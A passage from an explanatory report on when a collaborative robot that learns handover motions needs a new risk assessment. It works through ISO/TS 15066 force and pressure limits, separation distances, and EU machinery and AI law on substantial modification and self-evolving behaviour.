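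The load matters less than the speed. If a heavier part raised the effective mass from 12 to 15 kg, the force at 0.4 m per second would rise only from 192 to 209 newtons. The colleague's movement matters more, because v is the speed of the arm relative to the person. If the colleague leans in at 0.2 m per second while the arm approaches at 0.4, the force is 288 newtons, which exceeds the limit even though the robot did exactly what the engineer approved.

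### Where the limits come from

The 280-newton limit is less exact than it looks. According to *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), researchers reviewed 180 publications on injuries and chose force limits meant to stay below the lowest grade on a common injury scale. For lasting contact with the chest, the limit was 140 newtons. Two older studies suggested that people tolerate at least twice as much force in a brief impact, so the chest limit for brief impacts was set at 280 newtons. The limits for the skull, forehead and face are not raised for brief impacts.

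The pressure limits come from a University of Mainz project in which researchers pressed on points across the bodies of 100 people until the pressure began to hurt. They pressed slowly with a small angular plunger, according to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*. Each limit is the third quartile of the measured thresholds. About three quarters of the subjects would already have begun to feel pain at that pressure, so an arm that meets the limits can still hurt people.

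In *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, Behrens, Pliske and colleagues call most of the limits in TS 15066 preliminary. A later report for DGUV describes tests on more than 100 people, using a pendulum for impacts and a pressing device for pinches. The Fraunhofer IFF institute used the results to calculate new limits for all 29 body locations. According to the report, no one had ever verified the existing limits in experiments with people. This seems to conflict with the Mainz experiment and probably refers to the force limits rather than the pressure limits. If ISO adopts new limits, an application that passed under the old ones could fail even if the robot has not changed.

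### A slower path that traps someone

The calculation so far assumes that the colleague can recoil. If the learned path can press them against a fixture, the body part cannot move away, so it behaves like an infinitely heavy mass and μ rises to the robot's full 12 kg. If the contact also lasts, the lower force limit applies, which is 140 newtons for the chest.

Suppose the worker demonstrated the handover across open space at 0.4 m per second, with a contact force of 192 newtons, below the limit of 280. The robot then learns a path that is a quarter slower, at 0.3 m per second, but can press the colleague's chest against a tall fixture. The force falls to 164 newtons, but the limit for this kind of contact is 140, so the learned motion fails the assessment.

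The table gives the highest permissible speeds for the same 12 kg robot. It uses the stiffnesses, masses and force limits from TS 15066, as listed by DGUV and in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023). The last column assumes that the body part cannot move and that the lower limit applies.

| Body region | Stiffness (N/mm) | Body mass (kg) | Force limit, lasting / brief (N) | Top speed if free to recoil (m/s) | Top speed if pinned (m/s) |
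|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 75 | 4.4 | 65 / 65 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Chest | 25 | 40 | 140 / 280 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Abdomen | 10 | 40 | 110 / 220 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| Lower arm and wrist | 40 | 2 | 160 / 320 | 1.22 | 0.23 |
| Hand and fingers | 75 | 0.6 | 140 / 280 | 1.35 | 0.15 |

The hand is the body part most likely to be in the way during a handover, and it has the widest gap between the speed limits for free and trapped contact. The arm may hit a free hand at up to 1.35 m/s, because the hand is light and gets knocked aside, but the limit drops to 0.15 m/s if the hand is lying on the bench under the part. Lowering the path by a few centimetres can therefore matter more than doubling the speed, if it means the arm would trap the hand instead of knocking it aside.

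TS 15066 does not use an infinite mass for a pinned body part. An engineer who only lowers the force limit and keeps the hand's mass at 0.6 kg gets 0.68 m per second, more than four times the figure in the table. Zanella and colleagues consider the infinite mass more appropriate and warn that the ISO method may underestimate the risk in such cases. The choice hardly matters for the chest, because its mass of 40 kg is already much greater than the robot's. The path at 0.3 m per second fails with either mass.

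There is also some dispute about which limit applies. Many arms detect a collision and back away at once, so they may pin a hand for only a fraction of a second. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, show that the specification defines lasting contact in one place by whether the person can recoil, and in another by both that and how long the force continues. A short pinch therefore fits neither category cleanly. DGUV's guide compares the first peak with the higher limit and the force that remains with the lower one. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) sets the boundary between short and lasting contact at half a second for the back of the hand. On that reading, the path that traps the chest could still pass, because its force of 164 newtons is below the higher limit of 280, but only if the arm reliably let go in time. The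 engineer would have to demonstrate that separately.

Kirschner and colleagues also checked the formula against four commercial arms. They calculated the speed at which each arm should hit a pinned hand with 280 newtons, then drove the arm into a measuring device at that speed. The device recorded between 228 and 427 newtons. Treating the pinned hand as a free 0.6 kg mass gives speeds of around 1.25 m per second, which they did not test because they expected the force to exceed the device's 500-newton limit. For contacts with the back, however, the formula mostly predicted more force than they measured.

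In their tests on a pinned hand, all four arms hit between 27% and 46% harder when the contact was 10 to 20 cm closer to the robot's base, at the same speed. One arm's force rose from 292 to 427 newtons. The tests on the back showed the same pattern, except that one arm hit less hard closer to its base. The "half the moving mass" rule cannot account for these differences because it gives the same mass everywhere, whereas the mass a person feels depends on how the arm is bent and which way it is moving. Zanella and colleagues add that in some postures the rule gives too small a mass and therefore permits too high a speed. If a policy has learned to hand the part over 20 cm closer to the base, the old force reading no longer applies, even if the speed is identical.

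### How far away a person has to be

For speed and separation monitoring, an engineer calculates how close a person may come before the robot has to begin stopping. The formula now stands in Annex L of the 2025 standard. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, who compared the old and new editions chapter by chapter, trace it to clause 5.5.4 of TS 15066. If both speeds stay constant until the brakes act, it reads

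S = v_h (T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The person approaches at speed v_h throughout the system's reaction time (T_r) and the arm's stopping time (T_s). The arm continues at speed v_r during the reaction time and then covers the braking distance S_s. C allows for how far a hand can get past the sensor before it is detected. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

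ISO 13855, the standard on placing protective sensors, sets the person's speed. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives the values as 1.6 m per second for someone walking and 2.0 m per second for a reaching hand or arm. The table assumes a person walking towards the bench, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and an arm that brakes at a constant rate, so its braking distance is half its speed times its stopping time. It also assumes that the arm takes 0.3 seconds to stop from 0.5 m per second and 0.5 seconds from 1.0 m per second. The table leaves out C, Z_d and Z_r because they do not depend on the arm's speed.

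| Part of the distance | Arm at 0.5 m/s | Arm at 1.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks while the system reacts and the arm stops | 0.64 m | 0.96 m |
| Arm moves before the brakes act | 0.05 m | 0.10 m |
| Arm moves while braking | 0.08 m | 0.25 m |
| Total without fixed allowances | 0.77 m | 1.31 m |

More than half of the extra distance comes from the person, who keeps walking toward the arm until it stops. Anything that lengthens the stopping time therefore increases the distance needed, even if the arm moves no faster. Braking distance depends partly on the arm's posture, as Kirschner and colleagues note, so a learned path that extends the arm further may need more room.

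Suppose the scanner still triggers at 0.77 m after the robot has learned to move at 1.0 m per second. The arm and the walking person collide about 0.3 seconds after the trigger, while the arm is still moving at 0.58 m per second. This happens even though the safety function works as set, because the engineer set the trigger distance for a slower motion.

The allowances can be a substantial part of the total. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) uses 12 cm, made up of 8 cm for intrusion and 2 cm for each of the two position errors. The total also depends on how fast the person is assumed to move. The paper assumes a top speed of 0.8 m per second because its workspace is small, and this value would halve the walking part of both totals in the table.

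A learned path can use up the distance even if the robot's speed doesn't change. If the scanner watches a fixed zone in front of the bench and the learned path reaches 20 cm further towards the walkway, the person has 20 cm less distance from the robot. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* raises a related problem with walking robots, which can move towards the edge of their own protected zone. Their stopping time also depends on how the balancing policy reacts, so an engineer can only use the worst stopping time measured.

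None of this covers the handover itself, when the colleague's hand has to touch the part. By then the arm must either be still or move gently enough to stay within the contact limits.

### Changes that a speed figure does not show

A learned motion can keep the demonstrated speed at every point and still introduce a hazard the engineer never considered, most simply by turning the gripper. At 0.4 m per second, the part hits the chest with 192 newtons. If a flat face of at least 1 cm² makes the contact, the average pressure is at most 192 newtons per cm². DGUV's guide gives a limit of 120 newtons per cm² for lasting contact with the breastbone and doubles it to 240 for brief contact, so the motion passes. If the robot has learned to carry the part with a corner pointing forwards, and the corner touches 0.5 cm² of the chest, the average pressure is 384 newtons per cm² and the motion fails, even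 though the force, speed and path of the gripper are the same.

DGUV therefore advises designers to turn edges away from the operator while the arm travels. A worker may do this without thinking, but a policy trained to deliver the part will not necessarily do it unless the demonstrations were consistent enough for it to learn the behavior. Chemweno and colleagues found a similar gap in research on avoiding collisions through the robot's controller. The methods often do not account for hazards in the workplace itself, such as obstacles or something sticking out of the workpiece.

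A new pinch point may not show up in the gripper's path either. Many collaborative arms have seven joints, one more than they need to place the gripper in a given position, so the elbow can swing to either side while the gripper follows the same path. If the learned motion brings the elbow close to a shelf, a hand could be crushed between them, a hazard that did not exist during the demonstration. An engineer who compared only the two gripper paths would find no difference. According to DGUV, pinching that can't be fully prevented should affect only the arms and hands, and anyone trapped must have a way to free themselves. Both conditions need checking again when the elbow moves somewhere new.

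The grip can change too. The worker closed the gripper around the middle of the part, but the robot may have learned to hold it near one end, where it can slip. A 2 kg part moving at 0.4 m per second has 0.16 joules of kinetic energy. If it falls 90 cm from the bench onto a person's foot, it lands with almost 18 joules, over a hundred times as much, and limiting the arm's speed doesn't reduce the energy gained in the fall. DGUV also lists picking up falling parts among the situations that designers should foresee, since it brings a person's hands into the robot's path when nobody expects them there.

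Some policies can reorder the steps of a task. If the worker always waited for the colleague to pull their hand back before moving the next part, the assessment may depend on that order even if it isn't written down. A robot that fetches the next part early could hit the colleague's hand while moving at the approved speed on the approved path. If the robot releases a part late, the colleague has to tug at it, perhaps hundreds of times a shift. Zanella and colleagues observe that little in current standards addresses this sort of sustained contact, which can strain muscles and joints even when no single force is high.

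The colleague may also misread what the robot is doing. Eder and colleagues argue that people treat any movement by another agent as meaningful. When one person hands another a bowl, a slow movement may be a warning that the bowl is hot, or a sign that the giver does not want to let go. They expect people to read the movements of machines that seem to adapt in the same way, and they write that only experience changes such expectations. They consider it even more important for a robot's signals to make its next action obvious when it chooses between tasks, because nobody can then fully predict it.

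The same habits can turn a harmless change into a risk. Suppose the robot used to pause before extending the part, and the colleague learned to reach in during the pause. After retraining, the pause is gone and the arm moves while the colleague is reaching in. The force formula adds the speeds of the arm and the hand, and the colleague has less chance to dodge, a factor that OSHA's procedure rates. Even a contact within the limits can make someone jump back into another machine. Eder and colleagues base their argument on research into how people cooperate and report no tests with learned robot motions, so the size of this effect is unknown. The possible risk is still a reason to ask the people at the bench whether the new motion surprises them.

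### Margin instead of distance between paths

A single threshold for every assessment, such as "reassess if the speed changes by more than 10%", would work badly, as the chest calculation shows. If the engineer approved the handover at 0.4 m per second, the force was 88 newtons below the limit, and the speed can rise by 46% before the force reaches the limit. If the approved speed was 0.55 m per second, the force was already 264 newtons, and a 10% increase in speed takes it to 291, which is over the limit.

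Measuring how far the learned path lies from the demonstrated one has the same weakness. A path that runs 20 cm further from the colleague, over an empty part of the bench, probably changes nothing, while a path 3 cm lower may pin a hand. The distance can help find motions that deserve a closer look, but a small distance is no evidence of safety.

Whether the assessment still holds depends on how much margin the learned motion leaves in each quantity the assessment relied on, and on whether the motion introduces a hazard the assessment did not include. A large margin in one quantity does not make up for exceeding the limit in another. DGUV treats a contact as failed if either the force or the pressure exceeds its limit, so contact with a sharp corner can fail on pressure even when the force is well below its limit. A new hazard has no margin to compare because nobody calculated one.

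The margin also has to be larger than the error in the method used to calculate it. Kirschner and colleagues found that forces on a pinned hand could exceed the formula's prediction by more than 100 newtons. Their tests did not cover free impacts on the chest, but a calculated margin of 88 newtons is not much to rely on without a measurement.

There appears to be no published numerical threshold for when to repeat the assessment of a learned task. Eder and colleagues write that the dynamics may differ "enough" but don't define how much that is. DGUV's guide lists a program change as a reason to measure the contact forces again, without specifying how large the change has to be. Kirschner and colleagues hold that TS 15066 requires new measurements every time the robot cell changes. They estimate that measuring takes almost an hour for one contact point and one body part, and more than five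 hours for three points and two body parts, which they consider uneconomical for workplaces that change often. The time required is the main reason a threshold would be valuable, and also why companies may be tempted to assume one.

The closest thing to a universal threshold is 0.25 m per second. According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), the final draft of the 2025 standard treats any contact below that speed as safe in a reduced-speed mode. The force formula does not support this for every contact. At 0.25 m per second, the 12 kg robot would press a pinned hand with a peak force of about 237 newtons, above the limit for a lasting contact, and would hit a face with 123 newtons, almost twice what TS 15066 allows.

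An engineer can still derive thresholds for one bench. For this arm and this part, they would be 0.58 m per second wherever the arm could hit a chest that is free to recoil and 0.15 m per second wherever it could pin a hand, each reduced by any measured error. These thresholds would no longer be valid if somebody changed the gripper, the part or the layout of the bench.

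## What do standards and law count as a change that needs re-assessment?

An engineer can use the speed thresholds for the bench to tell when a learned handover is no longer safe, but standards and laws determine when the company has a duty to check. They use other tests, such as whether the manufacturer foresaw the change or whether the machine now needs another guard. A learned handover can therefore hit somebody too hard without meeting the EU's legal test for a modified machine.

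### A new policy in an old application

ISO counts the task program as part of the robot application. Taken literally, this would make every round of training produce a new application. A robot that retrained each night on the day's corrections would need a new assessment every day, which no factory could keep up. In ordinary programming, technicians move a stored position by a few millimetres without a new assessment.

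The definition states what an assessment must cover, but not how much of it must be redone after a given change. The standard's table of contents is a better guide to that, because it shows which parts of an assessment depend on the program. It has separate headings for the payload setting (the load the controller assumes the arm is carrying), restricted spaces, the parameters of safety functions, minimum distances, and the risks of contact between moving parts and operators. A heavier part makes the payload setting wrong, and a path that reaches further towards the walkway changes the minimum distance. If the robot has only learned to take the same part from another corner of the same tray, most of the old assessment probably still holds, though an engineer has to check the new motion to confirm that.

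ISO 12100, the general standard, is broader. Its 2010 edition requires designers to update the information behind a risk assessment as the design develops and when the machine needs to be modified. That information includes what the machine does, so a newly taught task would count as a change. But the standard is written for designers, and the worker teaching the handover has probably never read it.

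At the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), France presented a paper on an apparent conflict between EU law and the draft revision of ISO 12100. The draft would allow other solutions where fixed or interlocking guards are not practical, but France reads the law as requiring physical barriers. Some participants replied that guards should not be the only way to comply, and the group agreed that the draft needs work. The issue affects installers of collaborative robots because their robots work without a fence.

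The US standard, R15.06-2025, adopts the new ISO text, including its definition of a robot application. OSHA has no regulation specifically for robots. Its inspectors rely largely on every employer's general duty to keep the workplace free of recognized hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. That duty applies whether or not the robot has started a new handover. But ISO's contact limits aim to prevent pain, and a bruised forearm would hardly count as serious physical harm, so many contacts above those limits would not breach the duty.

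The German accident insurers' guide still gives users the most direct instruction, listing a program change as a reason to measure contact forces again.

### When a modification is "substantial" in EU law

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation will require a new conformity assessment from anyone who makes a *substantial modification* to a machine in the course of their work. A conformity assessment is the procedure a manufacturer uses to show that a machine meets the legal safety requirements. A change is substantial only if it meets all the conditions in the regulation's definition.

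The change must come after the machine is put on the market or first used. If an integrator (a company that builds robot systems for others) teaches the robot the handover in its workshop before delivery, the handover is part of the new machine and the integrator has to assess it anyway. The change may be physical or digital, so a new policy can qualify even if the arm's hardware stays the same.

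The change must also be one that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan. This condition is hard to apply to a robot that people buy because it can learn. EU law ties a machine's intended use to its instructions, so the manual is the first place to look. If the manual allows users to teach handovers of parts up to 2 kg, at up to 0.4 m per second, inside a marked area, the manufacturer has foreseen a definite range of tasks. If the manual only advertises the robot's ability to learn new tasks, the manufacturer has foreseen teaching in general but no particular task.

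The Regulation does not settle whether that is enough, but its preamble suggests that it is not. European Union lawmakers wrote there that the manufacturer's risk assessment should address the software updates and developments the manufacturer foresees, and nobody can assess a task that nobody has described. They also explained a machine's "specific application" as the well-defined operations for which it is designed, and "whatever the worker teaches it" is not a well-defined operation.

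The change must then affect safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk. A policy that points a sharp corner towards the colleague, or swings the robot's elbow close to a shelf, would meet this condition. Up to this point, the legal test is close to the engineering one.

The last condition is much narrower. The hazard or risk must require either adding guards or protective devices that make it necessary to modify the existing safety control system, or taking additional protective measures to ensure the machine's stability or mechanical strength. If a different remedy is enough, the modification is not substantial, however dangerous the robot would be without that remedy.

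The preamble is looser than the article. It treats an unforeseen change that affects safety as substantial when "new significant protective measures" are required, and doesn't mention control systems or mechanical strength. But a preamble can only help interpret an article, not override it. Member States made a related point about seat belts at the European Commission's April meeting, warning that courts would ultimately follow the legal text rather than an optional interpretation in a guide.

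The Commission had proposed a broader test in 2021. Its draft, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)202*, treated an unforeseen change as substantial if it might affect the machine's compliance with the safety requirements. The final EU law applies similar wording only to importers and distributors, who take on a manufacturer's duties if they modify a product in a way that might affect its compliance. A dealer who teaches a robot a new handover before reselling it therefore faces a lower threshold than a factory that teaches the same handover to a robot it already owns.

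### The legal test at the bench

Suppose an integrator sold the cell with the detailed manual described above, and the worker teaches the robot to take the same part from a new tray inside the marked area. The integrator foresaw this, so the modification is not substantial, and the original assessment ought to cover it. If the learned path turns out to pin a hand, the modification is still not substantial, because the definition excludes foreseen changes, and the fault lies in the original machine. Under European Union rules, a manufacturer that has reason to believe its product does not comply must correct, withdraw or recall it.

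Now suppose that nobody foresaw handovers past a tall fixture, and the robot learns the path used in the earlier calculation, on which the arm can press the colleague's chest against the fixture. The calculated force is 164 newtons, above the limit of 140 for lasting contact. This is a new hazard, and the old assessment no longer holds. But the company can lower the arm's monitored speed limit to 0.25 m per second, which reduces the calculated force to about 137 newtons. The arm already had a monitored speed limit, so the company has added no guard or protective device, and the modification is probably not substantial. This would be less clear if the company had to add a new monitored zone, because under EU law a safety component can be purely digital.

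If slowing the arm down is not practical, the company may bolt a plastic screen to the bench. The screen does not change any control system, so on the wording of the law the modification is still not substantial. The company could instead install a scanner that slows the arm when somebody approaches, but the scanner has to be connected to the safety controls. If the company has to modify those controls to make the scanner work, the modification is substantial, even though the screen might have protected the colleague just as well.

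The condition on stability produces odder results. Suppose the robot stands on a trolley and learns to move three times as fast. Its accelerations are nine times as high, so the trolley starts to rock and somebody has to bolt it to the floor. Bolting it down is an additional measure for stability, so the change in speed is a substantial modification if the manufacturer did not foresee it, even though the path that could crush someone's chest probably was not one.

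| Newly taught task | Foreseen by the manufacturer? | Remedy | Substantial modification? | Does the old assessment hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same part from a new tray, within the manual's limits | Yes | None needed | No | Yes, if it covered those limits |
| Path that can pin a chest | No | Lower an existing speed limit | Probably not | No |
| Path that can pin a chest | No | Fixed screen without wiring | Probably not | No |
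| Path that can pin a chest | No | New scanner that requires changes to the safety controls | Yes | No |
| Motion fast enough to rock the trolley | No | Bolt the trolley to the floor | Yes | No |

The legal trigger is therefore narrower than the engineering one. This difference is likely to matter often for collaborative robots, because lowering a speed limit is one of the easiest ways to make a learned motion safe. No court has yet interpreted the definition, since it does not apply until January 2027. The Commission is preparing a guide that will cover substantial modification. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a web page last updated on 11 November 2026, the four chapters published so far cover other subjects, such as cybersecurity and vibration.

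A company has to study a new task's hazards before it can place the task in the table, because the hazards determine which remedy is required. *Transformation of machinery* (2024), a brochure from FME, the Dutch technology industry's employers' association, helps companies judge whether a modification is substantial and stresses risk assessment and thorough documentation. The narrow definition of a substantial modification limits who has to repeat the formal conformity assessment, but every company still has to examine the new task to find out whether the definition applies.

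### Who is responsible for a task that a worker taught?

Under European Union law, if a taught task amounts to a substantial modification, the person or company that made the modification counts as the manufacturer of the modified machine. Consumers who modify a machine for their own use are exempt. A worker who teaches a robot on the job acts for the employer, so the manufacturer's duties would normally fall on the employer.

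The company then has to assess the risks, compile the technical documentation and keep it for ten years. It must also declare on its sole responsibility that the machine complies, and affix the CE marking. If the robot is part of a production line and the company demonstrates in its risk assessment that the modification affects only the robot's safety, these duties cover only the robot. For most robot cells, the company can carry out the conformity assessment itself.

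Many assembly shops already count as manufacturers. An arm bought on its own is partly completed machinery, and a shop that adds a gripper and a bench has manufactured a machine for its own use. According to the preamble to the European Union's legislation, such a shop must meet all of a manufacturer's obligations before it puts the machine into service.

A shop in this position is also the manufacturer, so it decides which changes count as foreseen. If it assessed a range of handovers and wrote that range into its instructions, a worker who later teaches one of them is making a planned change. If it wrote down the range without assessing it, it has avoided a substantial modification only by neglecting the first risk assessment.

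The supplier of the bare arm has a smaller role. It is responsible for the arm and the assembly instructions, but it cannot assess a handover at a bench it has never seen. If it also supplies the learning software and later updates it, the people who assess the cell need to know how the update could change the robot's movements.

### Limiting what the robot can learn

For robots that learn, EU law relies more on limiting the learning in advance than on repeating the assessment. Its requirements refer to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. The manufacturer's first risk assessment must include any hazards that could later arise from the intended evolution of this behaviour and are foreseeable when the machine goes on the market. The control system must not make the machine perform actions beyond its defined task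 and movement space. It must also be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it remains safe.

The movement space is fairly easy to define at the bench. An engineer can mark out a volume above the benchtop that stops short of the walkway and stays below the colleague's face. The task is harder to define, because "passing 2 kg parts across the bench" covers both the careful movement that the worker demonstrated and one that points a part's sharp corner at the colleague's chest. The manufacturer could define the task more narrowly, with a gripper orientation and a top speed for each stage. This would exclude more hazards, but also many harmless variations that make a learning robot useful.

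Another provision may go further. Manufacturers must prevent modifications to settings or rules that the machine or its operators generate, including during a learning phase, if those modifications could lead to hazardous situations. A learned policy is arguably such a rule. If so, the manufacturer would have to ensure that nobody can teach the robot a hazardous handover, whether or not the robot counts as self-evolving.

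A narrower reading is also possible, because a similar sentence in the same section concerns the limits of safety functions. Lawmakers may only have wanted to stop a worker, or the learning process, from raising the monitored speed limit, for example. The European Union also accepts that the state of the art may not allow manufacturers to meet every objective, and requires them to come as close as possible when it doesn't. This matters for learned policies because nobody can yet guarantee what a large neural network will do in every situation at a bench.

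The law also partly covers the colleague's expectations. Where relevant, a machine with self-evolving behaviour must communicate its planned actions to operators in a way they can understand, much as Eder and colleagues recommended. A light that comes on before the arm extends could warn a colleague who still expects the old pause.

### Does a frozen policy evolve?

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term clearly covers a robot that keeps adjusting its policy while it works. It is less clear whether the term covers a model that the manufacturer trains once and freezes before sale.

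*Self-evolving behaviour in machinery* (Intertek, 2025) notes that only a small subset of machine learning models keep learning after deployment. It nevertheless favours a capability-based interpretation, under which a frozen system may count as self-evolving if its design and training let it respond flexibly to new inputs. Almost any useful neural network meets that condition. Intertek, a testing and certification company, acknowledges that its reading significantly expands the number of systems the rules cover. It also sells AI services, so it would benefit from that expansion.

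The law's purpose gives this reading some support. In the preamble, the European Union justifies the stricter treatment of self-evolving safety systems by their opacity, autonomy, connectivity and dependence on data. A frozen network also depends on its training data and is just as opaque as one that continues to learn.

The wording favours the narrower reading. In ordinary language, a model with fixed parameters does not evolve, even if it reacts differently to different camera images, just as an ordinary controller reacts differently to different sensor readings. The rules on outside certification also mention both machine learning and self-evolving behaviour. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation* treats these as two separate properties. If every trained model were self-evolving, mentioning self-evolving behaviour would add nothing.

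The preamble does not resolve this. It exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen network can no longer learn, but its developers did not program its behaviour in the usual sense, so it meets only the first condition. The engineer Stefano Boy, in the abstract of his article on the Regulation, criticizes lawmakers' position on innovative technologies for leaving room for confusion, and this term is an example.

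The robot at the bench is an intermediate case, because its policy stays fixed while it passes parts but changes whenever a worker teaches it something. A cautious manufacturer would treat it as self-evolving even on the narrower reading, although one could argue that it does not evolve by *itself* because a person starts and supplies each change. The Regulation includes *partially* self-evolving behaviour and mentions a learning phase. Its preamble also describes machines that closely resemble the handover robot, which work on defined tasks in structured environments and can learn new actions there.

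Official guidance is late, and according to IBF Solutions, the guide's drafting group had not fully approved its draft on AI-supported safety functions by October 2026. The finished guide will not end the dispute either, because the European Commission confirmed at a meeting that it will be non-binding. Attendees also heard that the EU may list existing standards under the new law with restrictions, particularly where they do not cover new requirements such as those on AI. A manufacturer that follows an older robot standard may therefore still have to show separately that its robot meets the rules on learning.

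### When an outside body has to be involved

The dispute over frozen models matters most for certification. The European Union requires an outside assessor, called a notified body, to assess systems with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. A policy that only moves parts across the bench does not ensure a safety function. If conventional sensors and controls limit the arm's speed and force, the policy does not make a notified body's assessment of the cell necessary, even if the robot learns a new handover every day.

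The requirements are different if a learned system protects the colleague. Suppose a neural network recognizes people in camera images and slows the arm when someone comes near, which makes it part of the robot's safety function. A notified body has to be involved if the network keeps learning, but if the network is frozen, that requirement depends on how the disputed term is interpreted.

A policy can also take on a safety function without any new hardware. Barekatain and colleagues wanted teachers to show robots safety strategies for shared tasks, such as how to yield to a person. If the company's safety case relies on the policy to keep the robot arm away from a person's forearm, the policy performs a safety function. To avoid this, the company can treat the learned yielding as a convenience and base the safety case on conventional force limits alone.

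Even then, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026), a notified body's outside assessment covers only the embedded self-evolving system, not the complete machine. The notified body would examine the network that recognizes people, but not the path the arm takes across the bench. If the network's supplier has already had it certified as a separate safety component, the European Union does not intend the machine to need another outside certification merely because it contains that component.

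Certification by an outside body is little evidence that a learned handover is safe. The company that builds or modifies the cell still has to check that the network detects people early enough, given how fast the robot has learned to move.

### The AI Act and the Digital Omnibus

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has strict rules for "high-risk" systems. Until July 2026, these rules were due to apply directly to certain AI in machines, alongside the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, then moved machinery to a list of products to which only a few of the AI Act's articles apply.

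In exchange, the Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, detailed rules it adopts under powers granted by the European Parliament and the Council. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems on matters such as risk management, human oversight, accuracy, quality management and the reporting of serious incidents. They are to apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's own high-risk rules start to apply to AI in other regulated products.

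The law firm Freshfields counts the exclusion of machinery among the most contentious points in the negotiations. Supporters argued that applying the AI Act on top of existing machinery safety law would duplicate rules and hinder innovation. This argument has some merit. Without the exclusion, a manufacturer of a learned person detector would have to satisfy two laws about the same failure, and the Machinery Regulation already contains rules on learning that lawmakers wrote for machines. EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, adds in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that the stated aim is to reorganize the obligations, not remove them, but that the result depends on what the delegated acts contain.

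Trade unions can also object to that uncertainty on behalf of workers. The omnibus replaces AI Act requirements that were already written with ones the Commission still has to draft. The list of rules that the delegated acts must reflect concerns manufacturers and leaves out Article 26 of the AI Act, which requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at the workplace, and to assign competent people to oversee it. The Commission is unlikely to restore those duties through the Machinery Regulation, because that regulation is about products. The protection workers could lose may therefore concern how an employer introduces and supervises a robot more than how its manufacturer designs it.

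Neither side's argument changes much for an ordinary learned handover. Under the AI Act, AI in a machine is high-risk only if the product must undergo an outside assessment and the AI is either a safety component or the regulated product itself. The European Union has clarified that AI intended solely for purposes such as automation or performance optimization does not fulfil a safety function. A component can still count as a safety component if its failure endangers people, which a handover policy's failure might. But as long as conventional controls provide the protection, the machine needs no outside assessment, so the policy is probably not high-risk. In that case, the rules due in 2028 would not apply to it.

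### What remains for the employer

Workplace law applies where product law leaves a gap. The European Union allows Member States to set their own requirements to protect people who use machines, as long as these do not allow modifications that conflict with the Machinery Regulation. Much of this national law implements older EU directives. The 1989 framework directive on health and safety at work requires employers to evaluate the risks to their workers and adjust protective measures as circumstances change. The 2009 directive on work equipment requires special inspections by competent people after events that could make equipment unsafe, and gives modification work as an example.

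National rules can be more explicit. In Germany, employers must update a risk assessment without delay when safety-relevant changes in working conditions, including changes to equipment, make this necessary. In Britain, employers must review a risk assessment if there is reason to suspect it is no longer valid, or if the matters it covers have changed significantly.

These duties are much closer to the engineering test, because they do not depend on what the manufacturer foresaw or on whether the remedy is a scanner or a lower speed limit. The path that can press the colleague's chest against a fixture would trigger a review under both the German and the British rule. A new handover that introduces a pinch point at this bench would also trigger one, even if the manufacturer foresaw the handover in general terms.

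The weakness of these duties is that the employer has to notice the change and decide for itself whether it matters. The person responsible for the risk assessment may not hear about a new handover until something goes wrong. A substantial modification leads to a formal declaration and technical documentation that authorities can demand for ten years, while a review of a workplace risk assessment may produce only a dated note.

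The new EU law requires machines to collect evidence of modifications to their installed software or its configuration, so a retrained policy should leave a record. That record helps employers somewhat, but somebody still has to read it and judge what the new policy will do. National authorities can demand the source code or programming logic from the manufacturer's file if they need it to check compliance, but the provision doesn't give employers that right. An employer who wants to know whether the old assessment still covers the handover may have little evidence beyond how the robot moves.

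## Can fixed limits on the robot make re-assessment unnecessary?

An employer who cannot predict what a retrained policy will do can try to use safety functions to keep the arm inside the assessed envelope, whatever the robot learns. At the bench, this controls much of the risk, but not all of it.

### Assessing the limits instead of the motion

Suppose the engineer writes down this envelope. The arm carries one kind of part, weighing 2 kg, in one gripper. It moves at up to 0.35 m per second in open space, and at up to 0.1 m per second where it could pin someone against the bench or the fixture. It stays below the colleague's face and does not reach the walkway. If the colleague leans in at 0.2 m per second, the arm and the colleague's chest meet at 0.55 m per second, just under the calculated limit of 0.58. The 0.1 m per second limit is a third below the 0.15 m per second calculated for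 a pinned hand. The engineer then measures contact forces at the worst places the arm can reach, such as close to its base, and lowers the speeds if the readings are too high.

The safety argument now has two premises: every movement inside the envelope is acceptably safe, and the arm cannot leave the envelope. Any movement the arm makes is therefore acceptably safe. The policy appears in neither premise, so the company can retrain it every night without changing the argument. Fences worked the same way. The argument also covers movements that nobody has seen, such as the arm passing to the right of the tray on the eleventh run after passing to the left on the first ten.

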